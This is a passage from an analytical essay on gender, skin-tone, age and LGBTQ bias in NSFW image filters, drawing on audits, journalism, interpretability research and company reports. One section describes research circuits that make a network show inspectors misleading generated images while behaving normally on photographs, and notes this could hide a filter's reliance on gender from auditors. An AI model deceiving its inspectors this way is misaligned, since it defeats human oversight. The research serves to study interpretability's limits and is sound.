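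The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may usually behave better than that. Geirhos and colleagues call it an open question how often training produces functions like those in their proof. They also discuss an experiment by Borowski and others in which people looked at images generated for a unit and then predicted, better than chance, which of two photographs activated it strongly. But in each pair one photograph activated the unit extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly, whereas disputes about a filter mostly concern photographs in between. Participants also did better when they were shown real photographs instead of generated images.

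### Different pathways to the same score

Geirhos and colleagues also built a network whose generated images were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They started from Inception-V1 and trained a small detector to tell photographs from the artificial pictures that a search produces. They wired the detector into a circuit of six units. If the original unit responds to feathers, the circuit passes on that unit's response when the input is a photograph. When the detector finds an artificial picture, the circuit passes on the response of a different unit, such as one for doughnuts. The circuit still responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that maximises its response produces a doughnut. With a small change, the researchers could make the search produce the *Mona Lisa*.

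They installed such circuits for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss came from the detector, which was right 99.49% of the time. They also developed a method without a detector, which relies on searches usually producing much stronger responses than photographs do. They used it on a 50-layer residual network, the design that Yahoo's filter is based on, and made all 512 units of one layer give nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

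A company could use such a trick to hide a filter's reliance on gender from an inspector who only looked at generated images. There is no sign that Yahoo did this, and Geirhos and colleagues treat the circuit mainly as a proof of concept that a network can process photographs and generated pictures differently. They then checked whether this also happens in a network nobody has tampered with.

The test compares pathways, meaning the units that an image activates, layer by layer, on its way to the score. In each layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they responded to a photograph of some class, ranked them again for a picture generated for that class, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They put the result on a scale with two reference points:

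$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{generated}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the agreement between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{generated}}$ that between a generated picture and photographs of its class. With invented values of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.13, the similarity would be $0.03/0.30 = 0.1$.

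In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. There, a picture generated for "airplane" was about as different from real aeroplanes, in the units it activated, as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third, but some rise at the end was unavoidable because the search had selected each picture for its effect on the class's output unit.

The test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten generated pictures each, because the researchers estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years of computing. To check whether generated pictures differ from photographs only in being unfamiliar to the network, they repeated the comparison with photographs of things that aren't in any ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of thing had much more similar pathways than a generated picture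 and a photograph did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result.

A photograph and a generated picture may both score 1 on open_nsfw, but the picture helps explain the photograph's score only if the classifier scored both for similar reasons. In Inception-V1, the pathways for the two kinds of image were mostly different.

Similar pathways wouldn't be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while the generated picture shows a realistic cow in a meadow. That picture would pass the pathway test, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. If an NSFW filter had learned to respond to bedrooms, a generated picture of a nude on a bed could mislead people in the same way. Even a complete and correct account of the pathway would explain only how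 the network computes the score. The weights don't record whether a connection came from a labeller's decision, the choice of photographs or pretraining.

These findings don't carry over directly to Goh's experiment. The pathway test used pictures optimised with hand-written rules on Inception-V1, which has 1,000 outputs. Goh used a trained generator on open_nsfw, which has two. Pictures from Goh's kind of generator might do better on the test, because it was trained partly to reproduce a photograph's features inside CaffeNet. But they might do worse in Yahoo's residual network, where the same kind of generator struggled. Someone could find out by running the test on open_nsfw with a new set of photographs, since the test needs the network's weights but not its training data.

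### Perceptual bias and the viewer's part

Some critics of machine vision argue that the debate about biased datasets overlooks another source of bias, perceptual bias, which is the difference between how people assume a network represents images and how it actually does. For example, ordinary image classifiers tend to rely heavily on texture. They also spread their representation of an object over many units that help to detect other objects, so there may be no single part of the network that represents a body. Fairer labels wouldn't by themselves remove either tendency. Reliance on texture might also explain Goh's high-scoring deserts, whatever the labels were.

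The critics argue that the clearer a generated image is, the less it reveals about the classifier. A search without any image prior produces static, which they consider closest to how the network really represents a category. In their view, every rule or generator that makes the image easier to read also takes it further from that representation.

That goes too far, because in the experiment with altered images, clear pictures still reflected what each network had learned. Static isn't obviously a more accurate picture of what a network has learned, either. Nobody uploads static to a filter, and we can learn little from its score about how the filter treats photographs. Some networks also need less help than others. The CLIP models that Croce and colleagues had retrained to resist small changes produced recognisable subjects without a generator. But the critics are right that the prior supplies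 some of what makes a picture readable, and that balancing a dataset won't remove every bias.

The same critics still find generated pictures useful for detecting skewed training data. They examined pictures generated for the output units of a later Inception network trained on ImageNet. The pictures for "fence" seemed to include people confined behind the fence, and the critics found a few such scenes among the 1,300 training photographs for that class. The pictures for "sunglasses" contained reflected landscapes, and the training photographs were skewed towards close-ups of sunglasses with the surroundings mirrored in the lenses. The critics had also taken these landscapes for deserts, but the training photographs did not support this, so that detail came from their own interpretation.

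The sunglasses show that a viewer can be right about one feature of a picture and wrong about another. The risk is greater with pictures as abstract as many of Goh's and Elwes's, where viewers who expect to find a body may also decide whose it is and what attitude the picture expresses towards it. The researcher's judgement has already influenced the picture before viewers interpret it. Geirhos and colleagues, for their *Mona Lisa* and similar pictures, stopped each search at the stage that looked best, and noted that there is no principled way to choose when to stop.

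They recommend using generated images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at images from the dataset too. The critics could check the dataset for the fences and sunglasses because ImageNet's photographs are available. Anyone can use generated images to form a hypothesis about Yahoo's filter, but only Yahoo can check it against the training images.

### Where interpretability research stands

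Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, now focuses less on complete explanations. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in systems already in use. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

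In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that networks were never as tangled as researchers had believed. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis about both image and language models. One of the main cases is Inception-V1. When researchers first studied that network, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on design flaws and weak tools. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of those units were easy to interpret.

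Geirhos and colleagues ran their pathway test on the original Inception-V1, so flaws in that network might have affected their result. The flaws probably aren't the main explanation, because Cammarata found them in the late layers, while the similarity between generated pictures and photographs was lowest in the earlier ones.

If Cammarata is right about image models in general, researchers could examine an NSFW filter without generating any pictures. They could identify what each of the 1,024 features feeding open_nsfw's last layer responds to, then read from the weights whether that feature raises or lowers the score. This would be much better evidence of a link between a feature and the category than Goh's pictures are. It still wouldn't show whether the link came from Yahoo's editors or from its choice of photographs.

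Newer tools translate a network's internal activity into words instead of pictures. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another model's activity in text, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is close to the original. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. The researchers used other methods to check the cases they reported.

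These descriptions revealed, among other things, traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context. The method works on language models but may not work as well on a small image filter. Even if it did, finding gender in a filter's internal activity would not show that gender affects the score, because a network can carry information that barely affects its output. To show an effect, someone would have to change the apparent gender of the person in a photograph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changed.

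## How often filters wrongly flag women and other groups

Anyone can count a filter's false positives by running it on a set of acceptable photographs. If the photographs come with notes on who appears in them, the count also shows whether the filter wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) made this comparison in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* for three filters that researchers had used to clean datasets or check generated images. The first is a network trained on images from alex000kim's scraper, with the same five categories. Leu and colleagues counted a picture as flagged if its porn score was above 0.7. The second is LAION's small classifier on top of CLIP, trained on about 242,000 images, for which they also used a threshold of 0.7. The third is Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares a picture with a hidden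 list of concepts and has no training beyond CLIP's.

Leu and colleagues ran all three filters on two sets of photographs of people. Conceptual Captions, which Google collected automatically from the web, provided 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men. COCO, a research collection of objects in ordinary surroundings, provided 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men. Annotators had judged everyone's gender and skin tone by appearance, and the researchers left out pictures that showed women and men together. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures without people. They treated every picture as acceptable, so each flag counted as a false positive.

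| Filter | Photographs | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | Conceptual Captions | 18.53% | 0.66% |
| LAION's classifier | COCO | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Scraper-trained network | Conceptual Captions | 1.25% | 0.21% |
| Scraper-trained network | COCO | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Conceptual Captions | 5.55% | 4.11% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | COCO | 1.25% | 1.24% |

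On Conceptual Captions, LAION's classifier flagged nearly one in five pictures of women and about one in 150 pictures of men, a ratio of 28 to 1. It flagged only one picture without people. The scraper-trained network made far fewer mistakes, but it flagged women six times as often as men, although the difference between the two rates was only about one percentage point. Stable Diffusion's filter had a small gap on Conceptual Captions and a negligible one on COCO, where it flagged 45 pictures of women and 99 of men.

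LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's filter both start from the same type of CLIP network, so using CLIP alone doesn't produce a large gap. Much of the difference probably comes from the small classifier LAION added and the labelled images it was trained on. Leu and colleagues note that LAION did not explain how it chose those images.

The paper gives a rate of 0.397% for how often the scraper-trained network flagged the control pictures, which have nobody in them, but its count of 10 out of 11,685 is 0.086%. The two numbers may have been swapped, because 0.086 appears in the next column, under average scores. At the correct rate, the network flagged men more than twice as often as the control pictures, whereas the printed rate would mean it flagged men less often.

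The totals for LAION's classifier are also inconsistent. The paper lists 834 flagged pictures from Conceptual Captions, but its rates for women and men imply about 795. Even if the other 39 all showed men, the rate for men would rise only to 1.2%, and the main result holds despite these errors.

### Skin tone and age

All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin in both sets of photographs. The gap was again largest on Conceptual Captions for LAION's classifier, which flagged 8.35% of people with lighter skin and 1.91% of people with darker skin. The figures were 5.19% and 1.62% for Stable Diffusion's filter, and 0.73% and 0.10% for the scraper-trained network.

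There were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, and some of the rates for darker skin depend on very few mistakes. The 0.10% rate comes from one picture out of 1,048, and the 1.91% rate comes from 20, which is enough that chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Gender could still explain part of the gap, because LAION's classifier would flag the lighter-skinned group more often if it contained a larger share of women, even if skin tone had no effect. For gender to explain the whole gap, women would have to make up about 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and 7% of the darker-skinned ones, assuming the classifier flagged women and men in both groups at their overall rates. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but the paper doesn't break down the results by gender and skin tone together.

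Only Conceptual Captions had information on age:

| Filter | Child (0–14) | Young (15–29) | Adult (30–64) | Senior (65+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper-trained network | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

The paper's text swaps the age results for the two CLIP filters. It says that LAION's classifier flagged children most and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged young people most, but the table shows the reverse. The conclusion repeats the error by saying that children had the highest or second-highest rate with every filter. With LAION's classifier, their rate was third-highest, well below that of adults.

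Leu and colleagues found that many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or undressed, so bare skin probably played a part. Young adults had by far the highest rate with LAION's classifier. This would fit a training set whose NSFW images mostly showed young women, but nobody can confirm that without the images. The zeros for older people come from only 223 pictures, so the true rates could be higher. A filter with a true rate of 1.3% would flag none of those pictures about one time in twenty.

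### Heat maps of the flagged pictures

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture had triggered the filters. For the two CLIP filters they used RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture many times and estimates how much each pixel matters from the changes in the score. For the scraper-trained network they used Grad-CAM, which also colours each region of a picture by its influence on the result. Both methods work on real photographs, so they avoid the main difficulty with generated images.

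The scraper-trained network often responded to hands, women's faces, or the mouths of people who were eating. LAION's classifier responded mainly to faces in almost every picture it flagged. In one, it responded to a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. Stable Diffusion's filter responded less to faces and more to food. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, even in pictures without people, probably because their shapes resemble something on its list of concepts. The other two filters flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

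The finding about food is more convincing than the one about faces, because a picture of only a sausage leaves few other explanations for the flag. About 94% of the pictures that LAION's classifier flagged in Conceptual Captions showed women, so nearly any face highlighted in a heat map would be a woman's. Hiding the face also removes much of the evidence that the picture contains a person, and this classifier hardly ever flagged pictures without people. Showing that women's faces in particular raise the score would require swapping a woman's face for a man's. The paper concludes that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos, but the only direct comparison it describes is the one picture with both.

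### The Guardian's tests of commercial filters

The filters in the audit are free to download. Large companies also sell filters as online services, which often have a category for pictures that are suggestive but not pornographic. Google and Microsoft call this category "racy". Google Cloud says it may include "skimpy or sheer clothing", covered nudity, provocative poses and close-ups of sensitive areas. Microsoft describes racy images as sexually suggestive, but usually less explicit than those it calls "adult".

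For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two reporters tested image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs of women and men in underwear, exercising or having medical examinations. They found that the classifiers rated women as more suggestive than men in comparable pictures. A US National Cancer Institute photograph of how to do a breast examination got Google's highest rating for raciness, and Amazon's classifier labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and rated a picture of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

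In the best-known test, one of the reporters, Gianluca Mauro, photographed himself. Microsoft's service gave a photo of him bare-chested in long trousers a raciness score below 22%. The score was 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when he held the bra next to him instead.

The person in all three photographs is a man, so the test does not prove that the filter is biased against women, though readers often take it that way. It shows that a bra raises the score a great deal, even when nobody is wearing it, as in the third photograph. This still puts women at a disadvantage, since mostly women wear bras, but it would not explain why a filter flags women who are eating or playing sport.

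The Guardian also compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's service scored the women 96% for raciness and the men 14%. This is closer to a test of gender, but the pictures may also have differed in pose, lighting and style of underwear. Mauro then posted both on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the photograph of the women got eight views and the one of the men got 655. This was a single trial, and many things affect how widely a post spreads. LinkedIn said that it used automated tools, human reviewers and reports from members, but did not say whether it used Microsoft's raciness score.

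Whether a high score is a mistake also depends on the category. A photo of a woman in underwear may well be racy under Google's definition. If so, the complaint is that a photo of a man in underwear should have been rated racy too, and a filter could address that complaint by flagging both.

### Matched pairs and group averages

Mauro's photographs are close to a matched pair, which is two pictures that differ in only one respect, so that any change in the score must come from that difference. Leu and colleagues instead compared averages for large groups. Their audit shows how often the filters made mistakes, but the groups may have differed in many ways besides gender.

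Suppose the pictures fall into several kinds, such as beach scenes and street scenes. Let $p_W(c)$ be the share of women's pictures that are of kind $c$, and $r_W(c)$ the rate at which the filter flags them, with $p_M(c)$ and $r_M(c)$ for men. The gap between the groups then has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_c p_W(c)\,\big[r_W(c) - r_M(c)\big] + \sum_c \big[p_W(c) - p_M(c)\big]\,r_M(c)$$

The first sum comes from treating women and men differently in the same kind of picture, and the second from women and men appearing in different kinds of picture.

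Suppose 30% of the women's pictures and 10% of the men's are beach scenes, and the rest are street scenes. A filter flags 50% of the women's beach pictures and 10% of the men's, and 2% of the women's street pictures and 1% of the men's. Overall, it flags 16.4% of the women's pictures and 1.9% of the men's. Of this 14.5-point gap, 12.7 points come from flagging women more often than men in the same type of scene, and 1.8 come from the women's pictures including more beach scenes. Now suppose instead that beach scenes make up 31% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's. A filter that flags 50% of beach scenes and 1% of street scenes, regardless of who is in them, would give nearly the same totals, so an auditor who had only the totals could not tell the two filters apart.

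A matched pair directly measures the difference in treatment for one kind of picture, but it can't show how much that difference matters in practice. If one in a thousand acceptable photographs of women shows a bra, always flagging bras adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a filter's false positive rate for women.

Some studies use many photographs that are nearly alike. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises one that compared official portraits of members of the US Congress with the more varied pictures the same politicians had posted on Twitter. The portraits have much the same framing and style of dress. Most of the study's results came from Google's image-recognition service. Biometric Update reports that women's pictures received three times as many labels about appearance as men's. The study examined descriptive labels, not NSFW scores, but the same design would suit an audit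 of filters. Official portraits contain no beaches or underwear, so a difference in scores between women and men would be hard to attribute to the scene.

### Google's "racy" tag as a measuring instrument

*'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), an investigation by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, analysed over 20,000 images and websites from Google searches for phrases such as "Brazilian women" and "German women", using Google's own filter to identify racy images. The filter tagged more than 40% of the results for Brazilian and Dominican women as racy, compared with 4% for American women and 5% for German women. Many discussions of biased filters cite the investigation, although it did not set out to test one.

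These percentages reflect both the images the search engine returned and any mistakes the filter made. The reporters reviewed every tagged image by hand and judged the results still useful. Their review guards against false positives but not against racy pictures the filter missed.

The filter flagged 41 of 100 images from a search for "Brazilian women" as racy, but nine of 100 when the same phrase was searched in Portuguese. Both searches were for women of the same nationality and the filter was the same, so the difference must come mostly from the pictures in the search results. The websites in the results also differed by nationality. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to pages with sexist or objectifying content, such as sites advertising brides, compared with 16 for "German women".

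DW therefore provides good evidence that images on the web sexualise some groups of women much more often than others. Google acknowledged that its results included negative stereotypes and that the problem "disparately impacts women and women of color". A developer who gathers training images by searching for such phrases will also collect that pattern, and the unequal data can skew a filter even if every label is correct.

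Researchers still use NSFW filters to measure sexualisation in generated images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran Laborde's classifier on images from recent versions of Stable Diffusion to compare how often women and men were sexualised. If a filter of this type flags acceptable pictures of women six times as often as those of men, as the scraper-trained network did on Conceptual Captions, some of the measured difference will come from the filter. Researchers would need to estimate the filter's error rate for each group before attributing the rest to the image generator.

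### Do the women's photographs differ from the men's?

Leu and colleagues looked through the flagged pictures and reported that most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. They gave no numbers and didn't say whether they had compared these pictures with the ones the filters let through.

Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that the pictures do differ. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections, including the sources of both sets in the audit. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from a picture with the person blacked out, where random guessing would be right half the time. Using the background alone, the classifiers were right 66% of the time on the annotated part of Conceptual Captions and 61% on COCO. Using a list of the objects in the picture,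 they were right 81% and 76% of the time.

They also tested how much such differences could distort other measurements of bias. Hiding 10% of the objects in a picture changed the measured gender bias of one CLIP model by 16.6% on average, although the people looked the same. They recommend that anyone who publishes a measure of bias also report how much it changes when the surroundings change. They did not test NSFW filters, but the advice applies to the audit, whose largest gap came from the collection in which the surroundings reveal the most about gender.

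If gender itself had no effect on LAION's classifier, explaining the whole gap on Conceptual Captions would require some kind of picture that the classifier flags to be at least 28 times as common among the women's pictures as among the men's. No background or activity seems likely to differ that much. Long hair, dresses and make-up might, but annotators also go by these when they judge that someone is a woman, so a filter that responds to them is responding to much of what people mean by looking like a woman. On COCO the ratio would have to be only about 6.4, so differences in scene could explain more of that gap.

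The audit also assumes that all the photographs are acceptable, which is doubtful for Conceptual Captions because Google gathered it with little selection. Leu and colleagues suggest that it may contain more "NSFW-like images", and they mention some with a more sexually explicit tone. If many of the 748 pictures of women that LAION's classifier flagged were like this, 18.5% overstates its error rate. The COCO figures, 5.1% for women and 0.8% for men, are probably a better guide to how the classifier treats everyday photographs.

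The objection is right about the cause, since the audit can't show how much of the gap would remain if women and men appeared in identical scenes. But whatever the cause, filtering a similar collection will remove far more pictures of women than of men.

### The offensive pictures that nobody counted

Leu and colleagues measured only false positives. They explained that reliable collections of NSFW images are lacking and that downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems. As a result, we don't know how many offensive pictures of women and men each filter misses.

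A filter can have unequal false positive rates and still be equally good at telling offensive pictures from acceptable ones in both groups. If a filter adds 2 to the gap $z_N - z_S$ for every picture of a woman, offensive or not, then at a threshold of 0.7 it treats women as it would treat men at a threshold of 0.24. It wrongly flags a larger share of the acceptable pictures of women and misses a larger share of the offensive pictures of men.

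Researchers have found a similar pattern in medicine, where they do have images both with and without disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays. At a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in the same hospital. However, the models ranked images with disease above images without it about equally well in every group. In most models, groups with fewer false positives had more missed cases.

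It is unclear whether NSFW filters follow the same pattern. If they do, the problem is mostly where the threshold falls for each group; otherwise, the filter is worse at judging pictures of women. Only a test that includes offensive pictures of both women and men can settle this, so the objection leaves the cause uncertain. The false positives are harmful in either case, because a woman whose holiday photograph is removed gains nothing when the filter catches more pornography of other women.

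### Unequal groups and gender judged by appearance

The audit had roughly twice as many pictures of men as of women, and Leu and colleagues warn that such imbalances can skew the results. This is a minor concern for the gender gap, because each rate is a share of its own group. A small group only makes its rate less certain. The 18.5% rate is based on 4,037 pictures, so chance would usually move it by no more than about 1.2 points in either direction. The concern is much more serious for the results on the 223 older people and for the scraper-trained network's results on darker skin.

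Another limit is that the annotators recorded only whether a person looked like a woman or a man. These labels are right for testing whether a filter flags people who look like women more often, since the filter also works only from appearance, but they can't be used to answer questions about how people identify. A trans woman might appear in either group. Leu and colleagues also left out the COCO pictures where annotators had marked the person's gender as "unsure", which may be among the pictures that filters get wrong most often.

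### What companies changed after the reports

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The Guardian that her team had looked into the photographs and that the initial results did not suggest such false positives were more frequent for women than for men. This could be true even if all the reporters' examples were accurate, because the reporters had chosen which photographs to test, while Crampton was describing rates. Her statement included no figures. Google said that it kept improving its filter, and Amazon said that its service only supplies labels for human moderators to evaluate.

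Microsoft made the tests harder to repeat. In June 2021 anyone could drag a photograph onto a demonstration page and get a score. By July, after the reporters had contacted the company, users needed an account and had to write code.

Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* still lists "racy" as one of five categories, alongside adult, spoof, medical and violence. Microsoft still documents its racy score but directs customers to a newer service, Azure AI Content Safety, which became generally available in October 2023. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2023), that service rates undesirable content by severity so that people can decide what to review first. Rating severity avoids the word "racy" but still requires someone to judge how severe an image is, such as a picture of a woman in a bra.

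Some companies have rules that treat women and men differently, as Tumblr did in 2018. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial filter, includes "female nipples" in its main NSFW category but doesn't mention men's. By that definition, the filter could have equal false positive rates for women and men and still block many more women for showing the same part of the body.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Guardian's comparison in 2025 or 2026. HUMAN Protocol ran a small set of test images through Google's filter in both years, but did not compare women with men. The filter flagged a provocative adult image both times, but flagged a violent scene only in 2025. Companies evidently change these services without renaming the categories, so the Guardian's scores may not apply to what Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell today.

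### Evidence on LGBTQ users

An auditor can sort photographs by apparent gender, but usually can't tell from a face whether someone is gay or transgender. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) discusses this difficulty for queer communities in general and recommends that researchers look for unusual gaps in content about queer identity instead. Nobody appears to have measured an image filter's false positive rate for LGBTQ people as Leu and colleagues did for women.

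Leu and colleagues noticed that the filters flagged few pictures of men, and that many of the men in them looked feminine or did not conform to gender norms. LAION's classifier flagged about 47 pictures of men from Conceptual Captions and 64 from COCO. They don't report how many of the flagged men fit this description, or how common such men were among the pictures that passed.

*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) tested image generators with prompts that named different identities. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced some results with black squares, most often when the prompt included "transgender". Some of the blocked images may have been harmless, but the model also produced pornography that the filter missed. Because the black squares hid the images, the study can't establish how much of the blocking came from the filter wrongly flagging transgender people and how much came from the generator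 sexualising them.

The evidence is more direct for text filters. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) audited commercial services that moderate written posts and found the strongest negative bias against content about LGBTQ people, in every sample and every service. Because text filters learn from different data than image filters, this finding is a reason to test image filters but can't replace those tests.

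Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, asked queer researchers to examine such systems. At a workshop, four participants spent half an hour discussing an imagined platform that removes "sexually explicit" images. They thought the most important step was defining the category, because outsiders can't tell whose norms the definition follows. They also worried that filters would flag drag performers and transgender creators whatever the context, and that people would learn to censor themselves in advance. The participants didn't run any filter, and Pranav and colleagues present the workshop as a proof of concept. It is most useful for suggesting what to measure. For example, an audit that records people only as "woman" or "man" would miss a high error rate for drag performers.

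Complaints about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, increased in 2026. In November the advocacy group GLAAD began a campaign against the company's deletion of LGBTQ accounts, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026). Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cites another group's count of more than fifty such suspensions in one week. In *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine*, Jimenez Larios (2026) reports that leather bars and non-profits in San Francisco said Meta's review system was unfairly targeting them.

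These cases alone can't show that Meta treats LGBTQ users worse. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes mistaken deletions among users in general. If Meta had wrongly suspended 1,000 accounts that week, and 5% of all accounts belonged to LGBTQ people and organisations, about 50 of the suspended accounts would be theirs if Meta treated all users alike. Both figures are invented because the real ones are not public. The cause may also not be an image filter. *Stud Asks Meta For Help With Instagram Suspension* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that when Instagram suspended the Stud, a queer nightclub in San Francisco, its owners said the system had mistaken posts about trans events for human trafficking.

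### New York City's settlement with Tumblr

Before its 2018 ban on adult content, Tumblr, then owned by Yahoo, introduced a Safe Mode that hid many harmless LGBTQ posts. PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes* traces this to a rule that hid every post from blogs their owners had marked as NSFW, whatever the posts contained. The rule could therefore produce this disparity without an image classifier.

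Tumblr's ban on sexual images could affect LGBTQ users more than others even if the filter made no mistakes. Quartz pointed out that they shared fan art, film clips and selfies on the site that showed kinds of sexuality they rarely found elsewhere. They would lose more than people who could find such images in many other places.

New York City's Commission on Human Rights began investigating Tumblr in December 2018, the month of the ban, after reports that the ban would affect LGBTQ users most. The two reached a settlement in 2022. Robertson, in *Tumblr is settling with NYC’s human rights agency*, calls it one of the first agreements in which a regulator got a social network to change its moderation over algorithmic bias. Tumblr had 180 days to hire an expert on sexual orientation and gender identity to help train its moderators. It also had to revise its appeals process and hire someone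 with experience of image classification to check whether its algorithms were more likely to flag LGBTQ content.

The settlement is limited evidence. The commission never filed a formal complaint and gave no details of its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how large the disparity was, or whether it came from the filter, the rule or the human moderators. Tumblr also had a new owner by then, Automattic, which had bought it in 2019, had already added more human oversight, and appears to have cooperated closely with the investigation.

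A lawyer for the commission told Robertson that the city's rules don't require an intent to discriminate. In a case about a filter, a regulator would therefore have to prove only that the filter affected one group more than others, not that its labellers were prejudiced.

Tumblr also agreed to re-examine 3,000 old cases in which a user had successfully appealed against a takedown. These are unusually good data because Tumblr had accepted that each takedown was a mistake. They could show which kinds of harmless picture the system got wrong most often. But they cover only users who appealed, and they can't give an error rate. If 900 of the 3,000 had involved LGBTQ content, the reviewers would still need to know what share of Tumblr's acceptable posts was LGBTQ content before they could say whether 900 was too many.

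## How learned scores shape today's image generators

Developers use learned scores to choose the images a generator will train on. After training, they can also use a score to steer the generator towards certain images, much as Goh did with open_nsfw, although the score now often comes from a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

### How filtering changes the ratio of men to women

In the audit of three filters, LAION's small CLIP classifier wrongly flagged 18.53% of the 4,037 photographs of women from Conceptual Captions and 0.66% of the 7,069 photographs of men. If a developer had deleted the flagged photographs, about 3,289 of women and 7,022 of men would have remained. The number of photographs of men for each photograph of a woman would have risen from 1.75 to 2.14.

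If a filter removes a share $f_W$ of the women's pictures and $f_M$ of the men's, it multiplies the ratio of men to women by

$$\frac{1 - f_M}{1 - f_W}$$

which here is $0.9934 / 0.8147 \approx 1.22$. The result depends on the pictures that remain, so a filter can make very unequal mistakes and still hardly change a training set. The scraper-trained network flagged women six times as often as men, but it flagged so few pictures of either that the ratio would rise by only 1%, to 1.77.

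Filtering would also make the people left in the collection older on average, because LAION's classifier flagged young adults far more often than older ones.

### OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered DALL·E 2's training data, hundreds of millions of captioned images, to remove violent and sexual ones. Staff wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. They then used the classifier to choose more images for people to label.

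To reduce false positives, the labellers reviewed images that the classifier had flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To find the offensive images it was missing, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data. They noted which offensive images these versions tended to miss and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones. This catches more mistakes than Laborde's method of checking only the images where a classifier's output differs from its training labels. But more labelling can't correct a specification that treats women and men differently.

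OpenAI also used a low threshold for the final pass over the whole dataset, reasoning that it is much easier to train a generator on more images later than to make it forget something. The filters removed roughly 5% of the data, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

To test the filters, the team used the same settings to train two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered copy showed more men than women, and the filtered copy showed almost only men.

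The team then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. By the formula above, this raises the ratio of "man" to "woman" by a factor of $0.94/0.86 \approx 1.09$, which seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the first copy showed four men for every woman, or 80% men, a 9% rise in that ratio would increase the share of men to only 81%. To reach 98%, the filters would have had to remove about 92% of the pictures of female chief executives while keeping nearly all those of men, which is hard to believe because people in such pictures usually wear business clothes. Training may have magnified a small shift in the data, or the first copy may already have shown very few women. OpenAI gave no counts of the generated images, so we can't tell.

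OpenAI suggested that the filtering may have been unequal because the dataset showed women in more sexualised settings, or because the classifiers were biased, through either their implementation or the definition of the category. It did not measure how much each contributed. The gap in the audit could have the same causes.

### Reweighting the images that remain

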